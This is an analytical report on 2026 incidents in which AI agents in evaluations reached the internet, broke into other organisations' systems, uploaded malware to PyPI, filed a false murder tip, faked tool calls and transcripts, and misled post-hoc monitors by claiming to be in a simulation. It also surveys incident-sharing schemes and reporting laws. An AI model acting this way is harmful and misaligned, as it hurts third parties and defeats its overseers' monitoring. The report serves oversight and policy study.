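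Investigators also revised their account of why the attack happened. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to cheat by getting the benchmark's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. A victim can often work out from its own logs what an intruder did, but it needs the developer's traces to find out why.

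### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done something similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on July 23, two days after the announcement. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after seeing signs of internet access. By July 24 it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations.

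All six runs used exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations on July 27, and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

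In one case, an outside security system did catch a malicious package, which Claude had uploaded to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's system removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The automatic removal limited the damage but did not alert Anthropic that its model was publishing malware, and nobody seems to have traced the package back to Anthropic until Anthropic searched its own records.

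The first search was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The incident had gone undiscovered for at least six months, and Anthropic might not have found it when it did without the request for an outside review.

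Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, which would have been hard to find by random sampling. Anthropic samples part of its internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%, and a random sample at that rate would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven. But each run involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, so real-time monitoring should have found them easily, and even a monitor that took an hour to react could have interrupted them. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

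Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably, but monitors that read Claude's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI case, because Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them. The first pass of the wide search was less vulnerable to this problem because it looked for public network addresses, which appear in a transcript whether or not the model thinks they are real.

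Anthropic explained the incidents publicly before it had fully investigated them. On July 30, six days after finding them, it said that Claude had believed the targets were part of the exercise and that the cause was closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Waiting would still have been worse for the affected organisations, because they needed to know which systems Claude had entered. Anthropic could tell them that without knowing why Claude had entered them.

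### Government websites and a government's own test

Anthropic discovered the invented murder tip on September 28, a few weeks after it reported the results of its wide search. The discovery is consistent with those results, because a false tip is much less serious than breaking into a company. But there could still have been many less serious incidents, since the reported finding was only that there were "no others of similar or worse severity".

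A monitor that compared Claude Haiku 4.5's actions with its instructions might well have allowed the tip. The model was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. According to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything with destructive consequences. They did not explicitly forbid submitting forms.

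*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that police already had the tip in their records and found it there after Anthropic told them about it. Claude had left the name and contact fields blank, so even an officer who suspected the tip would have had trouble tracing it.

The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The statement says that Anthropic shut down the automated test on September 28, after discovering the tip, so the test was apparently still in use ten weeks after the tip was submitted. A long detection lag is harmful partly because whatever caused the first incident can go on causing others.

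Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the tip together on October 9. It said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. OpenAI had already disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September.

The UK AI Security Institute's case differs because the institute was running the model itself. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code in tests the institute reported on August 4. Anthropic explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an alarm for unexpected internet connections, which would have caught the Irregular cases, would not have helped here. Someone had to look at what the model was doing online, and the institute was better placed than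 Anthropic to do so.

### The dates compared

The table covers some of the cases disclosed by October 9, 2026. Notification lags end when the affected party was notified or, for the package server, when the software's maker was notified. A blank cell means only that the report cites no source for that date, and does not imply that the company withheld it.

| Case | Event | First noticed by | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public told | Detection lag | Notification lag |
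|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server | June 26 | OpenAI, after a crash | July 5 | July 6 (JFrog) | By August 26 | 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | 11 days | Same day |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, searching transcripts | July 24 | July 27 (two reached) | July 30 | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days |
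| Claude breaks into further systems | January | Anthropic, preparing an outside review | August | | September | 6 to 8 months | |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | | The institute | | | August 4 | | |
| Claude sends a false tip to police | July 18 | Anthropic | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | 72 days | 9 days |
| Claude files visa applications | | | | | October 9 | | |
| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | September | OpenAI's monitors | September | | | Within 15 minutes | |
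| OpenAI breach reported to Australia | | | | | | 84 days for both lags together | |

Where both lags are known, most of the delay came before the developer knew of the incident. This is true of the Philadelphia tip, and even more so of the earliest of the three break-ins, where the notification lag was three days of a total delay of about three months. Faster notification after discovery, or a legal deadline that starts at discovery, would therefore have helped these victims only a little. The same may not hold for incidents that companies were slower to admit, which are less likely to appear in a table like this one.

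Hugging Face is the only outside victim in the table known to have detected an intrusion itself. It is a technology company with its own security team and AI tools for reading its logs. The organisations that Claude broke into did not notice, even though Claude used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. A warning system that relies on complaints from victims would have missed most of these incidents.

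The automated alarms in OpenAI's account of the summer all concerned its own network: the scan in June, the crash in July and the unusual account activity two weeks later. Companies have long had tools for detecting attacks on themselves, but they had far less in place to detect their own systems attacking someone else. OpenAI's quick detection of the September case suggests that this has improved, though it is one case that OpenAI chose to publicise.

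### The incidents that nobody has found

A detection rate can't be calculated from a table like this, even by counting how often the developer noticed before anyone else. The rate is the number of incidents detected divided by the number that occurred, and the table contains only detected ones. These nine incidents would make a detection rate of 100% if they were the only ones in 2026, but 10% if there were 90.

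The lags are also biased downward, because incidents with long lags may not have surfaced yet. Suppose incidents take 0 to 12 months to surface, with every delay equally likely, so that the true average is six months. Someone who looks in early December at incidents from early July would see only those that surfaced within five months. Their average lag would be two and a half months, and 58% of the incidents would still be hidden. The January case has the longest lag in the table partly because it is the oldest, since an incident from September could not have shown a lag of seven months by December.

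Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two searches. If the searches are independent, they can estimate the first search's detection rate as the share of the second search's finds that the first had already made. Anthropic's second search turned up four incidents, three of which its first search had already found. That implies a detection rate of 75% and a total of 3 / 0.75 = 4 incidents, so none would remain undiscovered.

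I would give that estimate no weight, because four cases are very few and the staff who designed the second search already knew about all of them. Both searches looked for internet access, so neither was designed to find an agent that did something harmful inside the company's own network.

A developer can measure its detection rate for incidents it stages, because it knows how many it staged. How well that rate applies to real incidents depends on how closely the staged ones resemble them. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to stage an attack that hundreds of agents organised using folder names on a package server.

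The number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company looks. Anthropic has four break-ins on record partly because it searched its old transcripts. The table omits Google and Meta, though both disclosed cases between July and October, so it cannot show which developer's agents behave best. METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Consistent logs would make the companies' figures easier to compare, but they would still miss incidents that nobody noticed.

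## What do AI developers tell one another?

The best-documented case of one AI developer's warning changing what another did is OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, which prompted Anthropic to search its old evaluation runs and then to stop its cyber evaluations. But this was a public announcement, and it came late. OpenAI had told the maker of its package server about the vulnerability on July 6. A message to other developers that day, saying that test agents had taken over a server, might have started Anthropic's search two weeks earlier. (Anthropic may have heard something privately, but evidently not enough to make it look.)

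Public announcements also have to leave out anything that would help an attacker, such as the text of a jailbreak that still works, so developers need a private channel to share those details.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main private channel between AI developers, and has had a mandate to build one since it launched in July 2023. In March 2025, all six member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most capable models. The arrangement is a pilot and is limited to those six companies.

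According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Forum staff spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. They also tested briefings on members' published work. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen, the Forum notified researchers doing similar work at the other companies. Because the information was already public, the briefings mainly helped it reach the right people. The Forum doesn't report what those researchers did with it.

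The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists with examples:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples are jailbreaks and *data poisoning*, where someone plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they got in, and technical clues for recognising them.
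- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

This list doesn't include incidents. OpenAI could have described the Hugging Face breach to the other members as a capability of concern, because it showed how well agents could hack. The flaw in the package server might have counted as a vulnerability, although it was in ordinary software and not in a model. Claude's invented murder tip doesn't fit any of the three categories well. An engineer who isn't sure whether the agreement covers an event will probably ask a lawyer before sending anything, which takes time.

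The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses:

1. detecting threats
2. monitoring for misuse and odd behaviour
3. finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems
4. improving safeguards
5. designing safety evaluations
6. training models to close known safety gaps
7. preparing incident response plans
8. safety research
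9. writing internal safety policies

These limits make it safer to share information with a competitor. A company that explains how its model became good at hacking doesn't want rivals to use the explanation to build a better product.

None of the nine uses on the list mentions warning an outsider, and the one for incident response covers preparing procedures "in advance". If Microsoft had learned through the Forum that a rival's agents were attacking Hugging Face, nothing on the list would clearly have allowed Microsoft to warn Hugging Face. The full agreement may make an exception for emergencies.

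The Forum has published very little about how an item gets from one company to the others. It describes a legal and technical infrastructure that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with competition law. Its executive director called this a "private information-sharing channel" in testimony to a House subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). In its public descriptions, the Forum doesn't explain whether its staff check an item first, whether every item goes to all five other companies, or how long this takes. It mentions no deadline, and since the agreement is voluntary, a member can apparently keep an item to itself.

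### Does the agreement work?

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, says that members shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year of the agreement. A company that receives a repository of several hundred prompts that defeated a competitor's safeguards can run them against its own model and fix any weaknesses they expose. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that are *dual-use*, meaning they could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

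The February update claimed that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety. The Forum's May brief made the stronger claim that this information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives an example of an improvement, names a company that made one, or says how many items members shared.

The claim is believable, because even one useful jailbreak repository would probably make it true. But readers' only source for it is the organisation that runs the scheme. The Forum has a good reason to keep details secret, since describing a jailbreak could help people use it, but that reason doesn't apply to aggregate figures. The Forum could publish how many items members shared in a year, how many days usually passed between discovery and sharing, and how often a recipient changed something as a result. The last figure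 matters most, because sharing information is of little use if recipients don't act on it.

As of September 10, the latest progress update listed on the Frontier Model Forum website was from February. The published results therefore predate the Hugging Face breach and can't show whether members used the channel during the summer.

The Forum plans to pilot sharing with frontier AI companies that aren't members, and to set up channels with governments where needed. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so developers outside the Forum, such as xAI and Mistral, could benefit from the same warnings.

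### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A second scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a proposal and would collect incident reports directly. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), published by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation for open-source software, invited comments on a draft on August 4. People from several members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, wrote the draft and modelled the scheme on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Nvidia announced the alliance in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face incident, and the Linux Foundation now runs it.

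Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the draft's main rules. Members would have to report three kinds of event:

- an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation
- an AI system breaches confidential information
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

Developers would also report certain near misses. They would have to keep the evidence, including the prompts, traces, tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Investigators can use traces to see what an agent did, and its permissions and credentials to help work out what else it could have reached.

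The draft sets four deadlines:

| Recipient | What members send | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisations | A warning | As soon as possible |
| SAFE | A first confidential report | Four business days |
| The public | A preliminary factual report, "when appropriate" | 30 days |
| SAFE's participants or the public | An update on repairs | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive also reports that customers must be told about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, and that the 30-day publication is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. Those constraints give a company's lawyers broad grounds to postpone publication.

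The draft also addresses Anthropic's explanation, given a few days earlier and later withdrawn, that Claude believed its targets were part of an exercise. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a belief that an environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty to report. A company therefore doesn't have to establish what its agent believed before reporting.

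SAFE would look for failures that recur at several companies and recommend ways to prevent them. It could also publish reusable tests and detection rules. The Linux Foundation wants it to be neutral, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. Developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could all take part, and government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers". The draft includes no formal safe harbour for companies that report.

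### How SAFE would have handled the cases of 2026

Anthropic would have met the draft's deadlines in July. It had found the break-ins by Friday, July 24, and tried to reach the three affected organisations on Monday, July 27. It disclosed the incidents publicly on Thursday, July 30, the day its confidential report would have been due.

The Philadelphia tip and the visa applications would have been harder to classify under SAFE's three kinds of event. The forms were on public websites, so Claude arguably didn't access anything without authorisation, and it didn't expose any confidential information. The three kinds, as Axios reports them, come from cybersecurity, and they might miss an agent that does something false or unwanted through a page that anyone can use.

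They might also have missed the early warning signs at OpenAI. In late June the agents took over a package server that belonged to OpenAI, so there was no breach of a third party's system to report. Only the rule on near misses would have covered this, unless OpenAI's own research network counts as a live target. A warning could have done the most good in those weeks, so SAFE's usefulness depends heavily on which near misses its final text includes.

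### Who has joined?

On October 9 the alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are members. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reports that Amazon joined on August 4. So two of the Forum's six members, Microsoft and Amazon, belong to the alliance. The other four have all disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents.

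Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback" against SAFE. But the companies with the most to report had not joined. In October, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was asked why OpenAI wasn't a member. He replied that several big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants, but he didn't say whether OpenAI had applied.

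The alliance also campaigns for open models, which anyone can download and inspect, and this may put some developers off. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models "foundational" to secure AI, and a company that sells access to a closed model may not want to endorse that view. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Google reportedly signed the open letter that led to the alliance. Letting companies take part in SAFE without joining the alliance would at least remove this objection.

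Joining the alliance doesn't yet commit a member to report anything. On September 2 the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and no news of its adoption has appeared since.

### An analysis centre and direct talks

An *information sharing and analysis centre* lets companies in one industry, such as banking, pool warnings about attacks on their computers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would spread information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, which the Forum's channel doesn't reach. It is less clear whether the centre would help with control incidents, because such centres mostly pass on warnings about outside attackers, and a developer reporting a control incident would have to warn people about its own product.

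OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been meeting directly. They held the first of several working-group meetings in July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong report. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the contacts on September 15 and said the companies don't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety.

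OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in talks to create a standards body modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) identifies that organisation as FINRA. The companies hope to launch their version by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, sources told The Information (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

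FINRA writes rules for brokers and punishes those who break them. An AI body with similar powers could make prompt warnings a condition of membership, which would improve on the Forum's voluntary agreement. But passing on urgent warnings, unlike setting standards, requires staff who are available at night. The three companies also already belong to the Forum, so the new body would have to recruit other developers to reach beyond the Forum's members.

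The White House accord of September 29 includes a company from outside the Forum, xAI, along with Nvidia. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary and imposes no penalties. Regular meetings are a reasonable way to discuss past incidents, but they are far too slow for sending alerts.

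### One near miss under both schemes

Suppose that SAFE is running as drafted and that company A belongs to both SAFE and the Forum. During a test that should be offline, one of A's agents discovers that a package server will forward its requests to the internet. The agent tries to log in to a hospital's booking system by guessing passwords, but a network filter blocks every attempt. A's engineers find the attempts in the logs on a Thursday.

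Another developer, B, uses the same package server but has no filter. B would benefit most from a warning, because its agents could try the same thing and succeed.

Under the Forum's agreement, A can tell the other members that afternoon. It can also wait, or decide that the agreement doesn't cover a flaw in a package server because the flaw isn't in a model. If B isn't a member, it won't receive the alert.

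Under SAFE, A first has to decide whether this is the kind of near miss that members must report. If it is, and if the deadline runs from discovery, A's confidential report is due the following Wednesday. Axios lists deadlines for members but none for SAFE to pass on a warning, so B may have to wait for A's public report.

| Who learns of it | Through the Forum | Through SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE's analysts | Never | By the following Wednesday |
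| B, if it is a Forum member | When A chooses, possibly the same day | Within 30 days, if A publishes |
| B, if it is not a Forum member | Never | Within 30 days, if A publishes |
| The hospital | The permitted uses mention no way to tell it | As soon as possible, if A considers it affected |
| Governments | Not yet | Perhaps, as observers |

Even under SAFE, it is unclear whether the hospital counts as affected, because nothing reached its computers. A could reasonably conclude that it doesn't, although the hospital would probably want to know that an agent had been guessing its passwords.

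The quickest way for A to warn B may be to bypass both schemes and report the flaw to the company that makes the package server, as OpenAI did within a day in July. A has no particular reason to know what software B uses, but the company knows who its customers are. It can fix the flaw and tell all of them to install the update.

But the update closes only one gap. B would still not know that an agent in a supposedly offline test had searched for a way out and then attacked a hospital, and B's own agents might do the same through another gap. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that there is no patch for this kind of behaviour. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports SAFE receives, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

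## What must developers report to governments, and how fast?

Joining the Frontier Model Forum or SAFE is voluntary, but developers must follow reporting laws, which require less than one might expect. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier AI, and until January 1, 2027, only California's is in force. The European Union's reporting requirement has applied since August 2025 and covers more kinds of incident. At the federal level, the US has a White House demand, some voluntary guidance and several bills that have not become law.

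| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
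| California, SB 53 | Developers whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | – | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
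| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | Exempt from freedom of information requests | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's row follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York penalties come from Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), which predates the final version. The 24-hour rule comes from a secondary source, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The dash in New York's row doesn't mean its reports will be public.

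The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms Illinois's 72-hour deadline and both recipients. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists the penalties and says the governor signed the law on July 6. The confidentiality rule is in an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

*Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (July 2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, also describes reporting duties in China. A provider of generative AI that detects illegal content or misuse of its model must "promptly" stop generating, fix the problem and inform the authorities. Providers of deepfake services must remove harmful content, keep records and report in a "timely" way. As the institute describes them, neither rule sets a deadline in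 hours or days. Both rules concern harmful content or misuse by people, so it is unclear whether they would cover an agent that breaks out of a test on its own.

### What is a critical safety incident?

The three US states use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four descriptions:

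- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the scale of a catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
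- **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt or anything very expensive is destroyed. If spies copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody was injured, the law would not require OpenAI to tell California.

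The harm requirement also weakens the 24-hour rule, which covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents and that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Suppose an agent takes control of a hospital's ventilation system but hasn't yet harmed a patient. The danger is imminent, but because nobody has been injured, the loss of control isn't a critical safety incident unless the agent also deceived its developer in the required way. Read literally, the rule for imminent danger mostly applies after somebody has been hurt. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the rule wouldn't require it to.

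According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the EU's maximum penalty is roughly fifteen times California's.

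A California report can also be very short. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

The state laws differ on when the reporting period begins. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. New York, according to Axios's report on the agreement, counts from when the developer determines that one occurred. The earlier Illinois text counts from when the developer learns enough facts "to establish a reasonable belief" that one occurred. If an engineer finds convincing evidence on Monday and the company's lawyers agree on Friday that it describes a critical safety incident, the Illinois period probably begins on Monday, while a company in New York could argue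 for Friday. Both periods are 72 hours, so the New York deadline could fall four days later.

None of the duties in the table requires a developer to warn the victim. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't list affected companies or other developers. The victim can still send a report itself. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal open to the public as well as to developers.

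### The EU's four deadlines

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

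The numbers of days come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign still has to report serious incidents, but has to show in some other way that it did so properly. The code's safety chapter sets these deadlines for a first report:

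| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Reporting a power cut is more urgent than reporting a death, probably because authorities can still do something about a failing power grid, and the failure may spread while they wait.

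The deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It can therefore leave the analysis of causes for a later report, which largely answers the Forum's worry that short deadlines produce unreliable reports.

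The EU code explicitly covers theft of a model's weights, even by the model itself, and doesn't require that anyone be injured. If spies stole a developer's weights and no one was injured, the developer would have five days to report the theft to the EU but no duty under SB 53 to report it to California.

### Washington in October 2026

Hoefer describes three steps the federal government took within a week. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications and false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. On October 15, the group held its first formal meeting and gave Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the defence department, the job of designing a process through which AI companies would tell federal officials about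 hacks, breaches and other incidents. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for control incidents.

A demand to report incidents "immediately" is hard to apply without a definition of an incident or a rule about when the duty to report begins, even though it sounds stricter than a 72-hour deadline. The demand also has no obvious statutory basis, since the US still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Companies may comply anyway, because the White House had restricted two of Anthropic's models in June over a reported jailbreak, and developers have reason to fear what happens if officials learn of an incident from someone else.

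Michael's process could supply the missing details about whom to call, about what, and how soon. Its scope is wider than that of the three agencies' guidance, because the task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as agents that exceed their limits. His post in the defence department also suggests that national security will shape which incidents count as reportable. That focus would suit incidents such as the theft of model weights better than ones such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

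The agencies' practices concentrate on what a company does around a report. Hoefer lists the main ones:

- preserve the evidence and reconstruct what the agents did
- keep logs that are hard to tamper with
- analyse the root causes and write an after-action report
- strengthen the controls before the system resumes operation

The practices also set up channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near misses.

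OpenAI's experience in July illustrates most of these. Its agents tried to falsify their own transcripts, so investigators needed logs that the agents could not alter. OpenAI rebuilt the package server after its agents took it over, and rebuilding a server can destroy evidence unless someone copies it first. If OpenAI had properly searched for root causes before resuming its evaluations, it might have asked why the agents were looking for a way out, and not only how they had found this one.

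California's law can give federal guidance legal force. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules. The document must set reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard, even if that standard is voluntary everywhere else. The October practices probably don't qualify yet, because they let developers decide whether to report.

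### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most important bill for developers because it could replace the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, split a 269-page draft into 11 bills, each for the committee that handles its subject. The FRONTIER Act, a separate safety bill, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations.

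Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the committee had not held a hearing as of September 17. Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

The original draft would block state laws on how developers build AI models. The block would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". A developer might then have one federal deadline instead of three state ones. Whether this would produce more reports depends on how federal law defines an incident. If Congress copied the states' definition, federal law would have the same harm requirement.

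S. 5601 is narrower and would cover only companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts for AI. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, as The Vanguard USA reported in October.

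These contractors would report known or suspected incidents that affect the security of their models, such as espionage, theft of weights and sabotage. They would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. If an incident presents an acute national security risk, they would have 72 hours to notify the Defense Department, which would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees. The bill would therefore cover thefts of weights that injured nobody, which the state laws do not. But its list of incidents mostly concerns attacks on a model, so an agent's attack on someone else would have to be reported only if it presented an acute national security risk.

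### Testing the thresholds on the Hugging Face breach

At a hearing on August 10, a California official said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, identified the official as Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

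Three of the four categories clearly don't apply. Nobody stole a model's weights or suffered a physical injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether the fourth category, deception, applies is less clear than Snow's remark suggests.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation, published after Snow spoke, showed that some had faked tool calls. OpenAI says it saw no attempt that changed the logs its monitors read, but the law covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring, and a technique can be deceptive even when it fails. A better argument for OpenAI is that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not be part of its "controls or monitoring".

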